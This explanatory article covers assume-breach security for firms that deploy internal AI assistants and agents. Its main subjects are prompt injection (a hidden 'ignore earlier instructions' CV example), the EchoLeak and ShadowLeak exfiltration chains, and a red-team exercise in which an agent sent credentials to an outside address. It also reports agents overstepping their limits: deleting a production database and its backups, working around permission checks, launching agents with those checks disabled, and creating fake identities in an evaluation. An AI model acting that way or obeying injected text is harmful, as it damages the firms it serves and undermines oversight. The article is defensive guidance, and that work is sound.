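# Assume-breach security for organisations that use generative AI internally

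## What assuming a breach means, and what an internal AI system consists of

Assume breach is a principle of computer security under which an organisation designs and operates its systems as if an attacker were already inside part of them. It is a planning assumption and does not require evidence that a particular laptop or account has been compromised. Defenders who adopt it still try to keep intruders out, but they also work out how far an intruder could get from each starting point, how soon anyone would notice and how the organisation would recover. The principle developed around office networks and cloud services. It applies to generative AI because organisations now connect AI assistants and agents to their internal documents, mail, code and business systems, and an outsider can sometimes redirect one of these programs by writing something it will read.

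### Definition and origin

The primary texts come from two US government bodies. *Zero Trust Architecture*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, one request at a time and with least privilege, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

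The National Security Agency (NSA), which issues security guidance for US military and intelligence networks, is blunter. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", and the two formulas appear together on the agency's web page, *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) gives a fuller definition. An organisation that assumes breach defends its resources as if an adversary were already among them. It therefore denies access by default, scrutinises every user, device, data flow and request, and continuously logs and inspects configuration changes, resource use and traffic.

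NIST's definition treats only the network as compromised. The NSA's primer also treats users, devices and infrastructure as suspect. This wider version is the one that matters for AI, because an agent is a component inside the network and may itself have gone wrong.

The idea arose from dissatisfaction with perimeter security, in which a firm guards the boundary of its network and trusts whatever is inside. According to Rose and colleagues, the US Defense Department worked on a design called "black core", which moved protection from the network's edge to individual transactions. In 2004 an industry group called the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting users based on where they connect from. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term zero trust.

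Google put the idea into practice across the whole company. Its BeyondCorp project began after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated 2009 attack, according to the project's website, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) urged firms to regard an internal network "as fraught with danger as the public Internet". Their example is a tool that Google's engineers use to review code. An engineer's request goes to a gateway in front of the tool. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it, and the engineer signs in with two factors. On every request, an access engine then checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the company manages the laptop and considers it in good standing, and that both the engineer and the laptop have a high enough trust level. The checks are the same whether the engineer is in a Google building or a coffee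 shop, and if any of them fails, the request goes no further.

Microsoft applied the same premise by rehearsing attacks. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (November 2014) made public an "Assume Breach" strategy that the company had followed for years. Under this strategy, full-time red teams attack the live production systems with the methods of real adversaries, while blue teams defend them. The practice has military origins and had spread from government to large businesses by the time iTnews published *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*. Microsoft's Office 365 security division measured its success by "mean time to pwnage", hacker slang for how long the attackers need to take control. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* recommends continuing with prevention while assuming that a breach exists or is imminent.

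### Zero trust and defence in depth

Assume breach is one premise of zero trust, an approach to security that grants access request by request, never because of network location or an earlier login. The two terms are easy to confuse, and the NSA itself has called zero trust an "assumed breach" model. The NSA primer lists assume breach beside "never trust, always verify" and "verify explicitly", and credits all three principles to NIST. However, none of the seven tenets that Rose and colleagues set out is called assume breach. The premise appears instead in their definition and in their assumptions about networks. A firm can also act on the premise without adopting zero trust. For example, a firm that rehearses its response to an intruder is assuming breach, even if its access checks are old-fashioned.

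Defence in depth means using several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it in guidance on AI agents that it wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. But a firm can have many layers of defence without assuming a breach. If its firewall, mail filter and malware scanner all face outwards, an intruder who gets past them faces no further controls. The NSA made much the same criticism in 2021 of perimeter defences with many disconnected layers. A firm that assumes a breach must place some of its controls between internal components.

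The NSA illustrates the intended effect of zero trust with an example in which an attacker takes over an employee's device. On a traditional network, the attacker uses the employee's credentials to map the network, gain higher privileges and move between machines, eventually reaching large amounts of data. On a zero-trust network, the attacker can still pass as both the employee and the device, but the divisions within the network and the access policy limit what the attacker can reach. The example includes no measurements. Rose and colleagues note that someone with a human resources employee's credentials and company device may still get into the employee database. Identity checks do little against an attacker who acts through a legitimate identity, and AI agents give attackers a new way to do so.

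### The parts of an internal AI system

An internal AI system has several parts, though users may see only one program, often a chat window. Suppose an employee asks what delivery terms the firm agreed with a supplier. The question goes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. The harness adds standing instructions and retrieves the passages that best match the question from a search index, a searchable store of company documents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The harness then sends the question, instructions and passages to the model service, the servers that run the language model. These servers usually belong to an AI provider.

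The model may answer at once or return a tool call, which is a single request to a tool, such as a mail search. The harness carries out the request through a connector, which is a link to another system. Connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI programs and tools. The harness then passes the result back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. The system may also save notes to a memory for later sessions, and it should log its inputs, the tools it called and what they returned.

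The model by itself only produces text. The system's power over mail, files or payments comes from the harness, the connectors and the credentials behind them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness provides no isolation by itself. Isolation depends on the environment where the harness runs and the controls around it.

The other parts of the system also carry risks. A search index gathers previously scattered material in one place, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that attackers are drawn to such a store, along with users' prompts and the secret keys for connected tools. Memory can carry a harmful influence from one task or user to another. Logs, which investigators will need after an incident, can contain private content and so create privacy obligations.

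### Three uses

How much an intruder can gain depends heavily on how the firm uses the system. The simplest system is a chat assistant that finds and summarises company documents. An employee reads the answer and decides what to do. The main dangers are that the assistant shows people material they should not see or gives bad advice.

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Many agents work at an employee's request, using access the employee grants. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent can read the firm's private code, check its fix with tests the firm has approved and propose the change for review, but it is not authorised to deploy anything. In principle, the employee is there to notice anything odd, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents can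 act faster than people can monitor them.

Other agents have their own accounts and start work on a schedule or when something happens, such as an invoice arriving, so they can run without an employee watching. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, in which case the payment system would not block the renewal, even though nobody asked the agent to commit the firm to a contract. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked a superior, and conventional software would have stopped because renewal falls outside its rules.

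Government agencies and vendors disagree about how much work firms should give AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. OpenAI, which sells agents, considers routine invoices suitable work for them, provided that any new commitment requires independent approval first. A firm that follows OpenAI's advice relies much more on its other controls.

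### Prompt injection

The invoice agent went wrong without an attacker's help, but an attacker can also cause this deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in what a model reads so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. The term dates from 2022. David C gave a fairly harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a language model to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate has hidden text in their CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, a piece of data has acted as a command, and the candidate has changed the result without logging in to the recruiter's system or stealing a password.

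This problem tends to remind security specialists of SQL injection, which goes back nearly thirty years. In that attack, someone types database commands into a web form, for example, and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

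David C argues that language models allow no such fix. A model receives one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from everything so far. The firm's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's CV all enter that sequence, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour instructions over data, marking which passages are data, or trying to detect attacks. But attackers can keep rewording the phrases a filter blocks, and training or marking only adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not enforce.

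David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. His argument rests on how present models work, and some later design might escape it, but a firm that is deploying agents now has to plan for the remaining risk either way. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the classical confused-deputy fault, someone with few privileges gets a program with many to act for them. Engineers can fix that fault in ordinary software, but he argues that in a language model they can only make it rarer and limit its effects, and that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the risk that is left.

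An AI agent manipulated by an attacker can pass Google's code-review check. Suppose an agent on an engineer's laptop reads a hostile comment in a file and then asks to change some code. The engineer is in the right group, the laptop is in good standing and the login is genuine. The request passes because the checks concern who is asking and from which machine. The attacker has changed the purpose of the request, which no certificate records. Rose and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2020, warning that an attacker might trick the software agents that manage network security into performing tasks on the attacker's behalf. OpenAI now makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent could do there.

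The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical firm that lets a procurement agent handle approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, the firm gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The firm is slow to notice because the audit logs record a trusted agent using its own permissions.

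Assuming a breach therefore has a wider meaning where AI is involved, because the compromised component can be a program with no malware in it, running on a healthy machine under its proper account. For a model that can call tools, David C puts the possible impact at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Other controls may reduce that harm, and the system's blast radius is the harm that remains possible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly even without an attack. For instance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

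### Duties of the firm and the provider

Who runs the agent determines which of these risks a firm must control itself. If the firm runs it, the provider is responsible only for running the model and handling the data the firm sends it. If the provider runs the agent, it is responsible for much more of the system, but the firm still makes the decisions about access and authority. The division below is based on OpenAI's.

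| Matter | Firm runs the agent | Provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Provider | Provider |
| Harness and the environment it runs in | Firm | Provider |
| Credentials | Firm | Provider protects those it stores; firm limits and checks the access they give |
| Who may use the agent, and which data and systems it may reach | Firm | Firm |
| When a person must approve an action | Firm | Firm |

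A provider that runs the agent also has to keep its customers' data and activity separate, which a customer can do little to check from outside. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply about its controls. In OpenAI's account, responsibility for the outcome stays with whoever deployed the agent. This is a vendor's view of where a vendor's duties end, and OpenAI writes only that responsibility "often shifts" towards the operator, so a firm should compare this account with its contract.

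Mixed arrangements are the easiest to get wrong. A provider may run the harness on its own servers while the connectors to mail or finance systems run on the firm's servers, so a single task moves from one to the other and back. The firm is still responsible for any connector it manages, even when the request comes from an agent on the provider's side.

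## Working out what could be compromised and how much harm could follow

The practical way for a firm to plan for a breach of its internal AI system is to go through the parts one at a time, treat each as hostile, and work out how much harm it could do before something else stopped it. Security engineers call this threat modelling. OpenAI recommends starting with separate components, which are easier to model than a whole system, and combining the results into a model of the whole.

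### The procedure

The firm first lists its AI deployments and records who owns each one, whose account it uses, what it can read, which tools it can call and where it can send data. The list should include tools that employees have connected themselves. Kiteworks' *AI Agents*, a post by a data-security vendor, recounts a breach that the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed in April 2026. Attackers compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool, then entered Vercel's internal systems through access an employee had granted to the tool. A list of the systems Vercel ran itself would not have included Context.ai.

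The assessor then supposes that an attacker controls each component. OpenAI suggests beginning with credentials, the environment where the agent runs, the gateways that enforce policy, and the tools. The assessor should also include untrusted content, which is anything the model reads that an attacker could plausibly have written or altered. For every component, the assessor traces what it could read, change and send, either directly or by misleading another component. For a credential, this includes identifying which services a thief could access with it.

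The last step is to find the first independent barrier on each path, meaning the first control that would still work if an attacker had taken over that component. An instruction never to send customer data outside the firm is no barrier once an attacker has redirected the model. A check in the harness is independent of the model, but it offers no protection if the harness itself is compromised.

OpenAI applies this test to a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, even if the agent requests them. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but it cannot put that change into production.

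Consider an invented firm with 2,000 staff and 5 million documents. Its assistant reads mail, looks up customers, sends messages and can read 10 documents a second. Nobody has restricted it yet, so it uses a single account that can open every document, and it can send a message to any address without asking. A first assessment of this example firm might look like this:

| Hostile component | What it could read | What it could change or send | First independent barrier |
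|---|---|---|---|
| An email from outside | All mail, customer records and documents, by redirecting the assistant | Messages to any address | None for messages; the harness has no tool for payments or deletions |
| Customer-lookup connector | Customer records and the assistant's queries | False records, or text that redirects the assistant | None; the assistant accepts whatever the connector returns |
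| Model service | All text that the harness sends to it | Any tool call that the harness will carry out | The harness's list of tools |
| Harness | Everything its account can open | Anything its account may do, including actions for which the assistant has no tool | The permissions that each business system sets on the account |

The email is the most worrying entry because any stranger can send one. The assistant's speed adds to the risk, since at 10 documents a second it can read 36,000 in an hour and the entire store in just under six days.

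### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the firm's controls have acted. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision, such as a manager's approval.

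At the example firm, the reachable surface includes all 5 million documents, the customer records, the mail and every email address in the world. The maximum completed effect is to send confidential records to a stranger, since the assistant can do this without a second decision. If the firm starts requiring an employee to approve each message to an outside address, the reachable surface hardly changes, because the assistant can still read everything. The maximum completed effect falls sharply, to something like a misleading message to a colleague. The effective blast radius shrinks by less, since an employee may approve a bad message and the assistant may have another way to pass data out.

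OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval can stop a reply from being sent, but by then the agent may already have read a sensitive record, which it could disclose by another permitted route. A firm therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send. OpenAI also asks assessors to identify effects that are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards.

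OpenAI provides no formula for any of the three, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the size of a blast radius. The three are still useful for ranking deployments or checking whether a proposed control would make a difference.

### Anthropic's four questions

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a shorter review for its own agents. Its deputy chief information security officer, Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, lists four questions:

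- What untrusted content does the agent take in?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How large is the blast radius if the agent goes wrong? Clinton's quick estimate multiplies scope, such as one file or the whole organisation, by severity.
- What can the firm observe? It should be able to tell the agent's actions from the user's and find them in its SIEM, the central system in which it collects and searches its security logs.

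The last question has no counterpart among OpenAI's three measures, though OpenAI covers monitoring elsewhere. The question matters because an agent does more harm the longer it runs unnoticed. Clinton cites a 2026 report in which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. In that time, the example firm's assistant could read every document eleven times.

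Clinton works through the questions for an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to technical emergencies. The agent could read production logs containing no personal data, post in the company's Slack and draft a report afterwards. Anthropic's reviewers judged that it read no untrusted content, because the logs and the chat were internal. It could not edit or delete anything, and the SIEM recorded every action. The worst outcome the reviewers could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a chat channel that was already restricted.

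In November 2025 Anthropic upgraded the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause of a fault before any human arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production. Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls worked, and the human review did. But the original assessment had treated Slack as a place to post messages, when the agent could also use it to direct requests to an agent with code access. When a firm lists what an agent can reach, it should therefore include any other agents that read its messages. A new model is also reason enough to repeat the assessment, even if the permissions stay the same.

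Clinton also underestimates the risk from agents that take in no untrusted content. He writes that their agent-specific risk is close to zero and that the firm should move quickly. But internal text can be malicious too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published two months earlier, describes staff sharing a working malicious prompt in the company's Slack for discussion. After someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, the team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An agent can also do serious damage without reading anything malicious.

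### Attackers, users and model error

Anthropic sorts the causes of harm into external attackers, misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. An assessor should consider all three, because a control that stops one may not stop another. For example, a filter that scans incoming mail for hostile text will not stop an employee from giving the agent a harmful instruction.

An outside attacker can use prompt injection or attack the harness and its surroundings by conventional means. A careless user can cause the same harm. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The employee ran the prompt, which included ordinary setup steps but also asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent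 completed the theft in 24 of them. The agent had little basis for detecting the attack, because the instructions came from its own user.

A malicious user can misuse an agent just by asking it to do something. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

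*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a count by the data-security company Cyera, is the main source on harm without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, reviewed the results by hand, and verified 344 cases as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these (55%), an autonomous AI system caused harm directly in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

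One of their cases is PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent was supposed to be working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It responded by sending the live infrastructure a command that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy. In other cases, which involved no deletion, three separate agent systems ran in loops until each had produced a bill of $47,000.

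The 55% is not an estimate of how often AI incidents occur without an attacker. In a longer version of their post, Halamish and Tokarev explain that they filtered the records to isolate damage inflicted by agents, which would tend to remove ordinary attacks. They also acknowledge that public reports over-represent dramatic incidents and miss those that leave no trace. The published categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases, such as robotaxis that stranded their passengers, have little to do with office agents. The two versions of the post also differ on whether attackers or unprompted agents did the worst damage. The collection does establish that agents have repeatedly destroyed data and run up costs by themselves. Of the 137 cases classed as real-world damage, 65 were deletions of data or code.

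This still happens with more capable models. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, during a July evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model working around broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching other agents with those checks disabled. The model was trying to finish the user's task. The incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, which could still mean almost 100 incidents in a million responses.

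### How often attackers can fool a model

David C argues from how language models work that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Test results give a practical reason to conclude the same. An attacker who fails can try again with almost no effort, so even a very low success rate per attempt can make eventual success likely.

Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which attackers adjust their approach as they go. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts, that each has a 0.1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

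1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

For the example firm, 1,000 attempts would mean one hostile email to every second employee.

If attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate per attempt would rise to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over 100 attempts. This is well above the 5–6% that Anthropic reports. One likely explanation is that some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts at a hard one keep failing. For example, if each attempt had a 1-in-70 chance of succeeding in 7% of scenarios and no chance in the other 93%, the average success rate on the first attempt would still be 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, attackers would have succeeded in only about 5.3% of them, and further attempts could never raise that figure above 7%.

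A firm's risk therefore depends partly on how attackers spread their efforts. If they repeat similar attacks on one well-defended task, 63% is probably too high. If they target many different tasks in many departments, the attempts are closer to independent and 63% is a more reasonable estimate. In both cases, the firm has no grounds to assume that every attack will fail.

Results also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported figures from several of Anthropic's system cards, which are a developer's published tests of a new model. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's results for a model it tested in October. In indirect injection, the hostile instructions come from material the model reads, such as a web page, rather than from the user.

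| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect injection, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
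| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect injection, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% | Cross |

Models are getting harder to fool, as the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on the same Gray Swan test shows. The trend continued with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic called its most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its injection tests. However, it adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

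Even so, the remaining rates are too high for a firm to rely on the model alone. If the 15 attempts on Opus 5 were independent, a 2.0% success rate would imply about 0.13% per attempt, and a 74% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Developers also test against the attacks they know about. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and developers have an interest in reporting that their models are strong.

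### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak shows how an attacker can cause a data leak by fooling one model. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) presents it as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit against a language-model product in live use. Zero-click means the victim does not have to open a link or approve anything.

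*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the weaknesses that the researchers combined in EchoLeak. No single weakness would have been enough, so a firm could stop such an attack at several points. The controls below are candidates for each stage, but nobody has measured how well each would have worked against EchoLeak.

| Stage | Control that could cut it |
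|---|---|
| An attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. | Keep mail from unknown outside senders out of the assistant's searches. |
| The assistant retrieves the email while it also has access to company content. | Separate tasks that read outside mail from tasks that read confidential documents. |
| The model follows the instructions in the email. | Design the system so that outside text cannot direct the assistant's actions. |
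| The assistant retrieves data from beyond the email. | Limit the documents it can read for each task. |
| The assistant places the data in an outgoing request that the attacker can observe. | Apply egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent on where data may be sent. |

Filters and better training could also help at the third stage, but a firm should not depend on them, given the success rates above. Limits on what the model can read and send can work even after the attacker has fooled it.

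Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both judged that someone with no account or privileges could use it to extract information over a network. The flaw is evidence that such a chain could work in a widely used product, though Microsoft has fixed the service and reported no known attacks on customers.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack used an email containing visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might have left no trace in the user's browser or on the company's devices. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.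 When a provider runs the agent, the firm may have no security control of its own at the final stage, and its assessment has to record that it relies on the provider's.

### How much work to give agents

Since the model can still be fooled, firms have to decide how much risk to accept. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend confining agents to low-risk and non-sensitive work. They argue that security tools for agents still have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature and that rules designed for people do not always suit autonomous software. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because it may be safer to simplify the process or eliminate it.

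Clinton worries more about the consequences of refusal. He thinks a security team that says no drives employees to connect agents without telling anyone, which he calls shadow adoption. The team then has no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. He concedes that approval without controls also leads to incidents. He recommends that the team find the conditions under which it could approve a use, enable it for a small group, watch the logs and then extend it to more people.

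The argument is plausible, but Clinton gives no figures for how often refusal has this effect, and Anthropic profits when firms adopt agents. The Vercel breach shows how dangerous an employee's connection to an outside tool can be, but not that a refusal caused it. A firm can look for shadow adoption by checking its network records for AI services it has not approved. Where shadow adoption is common, the risk justifies offering staff an approved tool they will want to use, but it does not show that the tool needs access to the most sensitive data.

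The two positions are closer than they first appear, and Anthropic's engineers recommend the agencies' guidance to readers. The two sides disagree about whether good controls can make the risk of sensitive work acceptable. On the agencies' advice, the example firm would give its assistant no access to confidential mail or customer records. Clinton would be more willing to let it read them, though he suggests that, by default, a mail agent that also takes in web search results should be allowed to draft outside messages but not send them without human review.

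## Limiting the data that AI tools can read

Any firm that uses AI agents has to decide what they may read. Many firms rely on their existing permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, draws only on company files and mail that the person asking already has permission to view. This is much safer than the example firm's setup, where the assistant searches through one account that can open everything. But employees often have permission to view far more than anyone intended.

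### Oversharing

Oversharing means giving people access to documents they do not need. It builds up over years as staff share sites with the whole company, create links that anyone can open and leave former members in groups. Microsoft describes it as one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. A payroll file open to all staff might once have gone unread for years because nobody knew to look for it, but an AI assistant can find it in answer to a loosely related question.

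*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help with her goals and learns from a restructuring plan that she is losing her job. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, told John that agents had revealed material information to the wrong employees in many real cases, but he gave no count. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders by CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. The survey found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears of exposing confidential data, but it does not show how often leaks happen.

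Suppose the example firm lets its assistant search only the documents that the person asking can open. A typical employee can open 400,000 of the firm's 5 million documents but needs only 8,000. If 2% of the documents in both sets are sensitive, the assistant can read 8,000 sensitive documents when it searches for that employee, who needs only 160 of them.

| What the assistant can open | Documents | Sensitive documents | Time to read them all |
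|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, through the single account | 5,000,000 | 100,000 | 5.8 days |
| Whatever the employee can open | 400,000 | 8,000 | 11 hours |
| Only what the employee needs | 8,000 | 160 | 13 minutes |

Limiting an assistant to the employee's permissions removes 92% of the exposure, and cleaning up those permissions removes 98% of what is left. The 2% share of sensitive documents is an average, so a payroll clerk's 8,000 documents would include many more sensitive ones than that. The figures also cover only one misled assistant. An attacker who misled the assistants of 100 employees could collect up to 16,000 sensitive documents, even after the clean-up.

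Limiting what an assistant can read matters because attackers keep finding ways to extract that data. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after one click by the victim.

### Cleaning up permissions

The clean-up starts with finding sensitive documents and checking who can open them. Microsoft recommends two scans for SharePoint, where many firms keep shared files. One, in its data-protection product Purview, looks for sensitive data on overshared sites and for risky links. The other, in SharePoint Advanced Management, finds sites with very large audiences, no owner or no recent activity.

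Administrators and site owners then replace company-wide links with access for named people or current teams, and remove groups that are no longer needed. They should look for a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which gives access to the entire staff. EPC Group, a consultancy, considers the use of this group on individual files the hardest problem. A site can appear well restricted while some of its files are open to all staff.

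The next step is to add sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential", to the files and emails that remain sensitive. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" without any rule that makes Copilot act on the label. The firm has to add a data loss prevention (DLP) rule for Copilot, or use a label that encrypts the file and withholds the rights that Copilot requires. Bertram found that even with a DLP rule, information could leak through citations, titles and the files that users upload with their prompts.

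Labels have also worked differently from one Microsoft product to another. According to documentation quoted in *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, one label setting kept content from Copilot in certain Office apps but left it available in Teams and Copilot Chat. Microsoft has since closed some gaps:

- Since 1 July 2026, files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest label among their sources, according to Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*. This protects the new file but does not stop Copilot from reading the sources.
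- In October, Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported that a label setting now blocks every content-analysis feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.
- A control to keep sensitive but unlabelled files out of answers from Cowork, another of Microsoft's AI tools, is due in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

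A correctly configured rule can fail too. On 21 January 2026 customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite DLP rules against it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that a code error let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The error put confidential text within reach of any attacker who could mislead the assistant, although it did not in itself show employees one another's mail, because the folders were the users' own.

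A firm can check for such failures by putting a labelled test message in every mail folder and asking the assistant about it after each update. Office365ITPros tried this with a fictitious "Project Bunny" after the fix arrived. Copilot withheld the content but revealed that a message about the project existed.

### Excluding sites and widening access

Repairing permissions takes time, so Microsoft advises firms to hide risky sites from Copilot in the meantime. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes the main tool, a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* presents it as excluding a site from Copilot's index entirely, but Microsoft's own description is narrower:

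- The files stay in the search index, and anyone with permission can still open them.
- Copilot can still find files that the user owns or has used recently, and can summarise a document the user has open.
- The setting does not work on OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files.
- On a site with more than 500,000 items, it may take over a week to have its full effect.

The exception for recent files is convenient for employees, but it means an attacker who misleads the assistant can still reach the documents those employees are working on. Microsoft also warns that hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers less accurate and complete. The setting is useful during the weeks of the clean-up, but it is a poor substitute for correct permissions.

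Once the firm has repaired some sites, it can widen access in stages. Microsoft's plan moves from an optional pilot to deployment and then to routine operation. A cautious firm could begin with Restricted SharePoint Search, which Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes as an "allow list" of up to 100 sites. Syskit favours repairing permissions instead, and points out that users may be unable to find their project files if the list is too short. The example firm could start with 50 employees and the sites they use most, then add each new site after its owner has reviewed who has access.

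### How retrieval works

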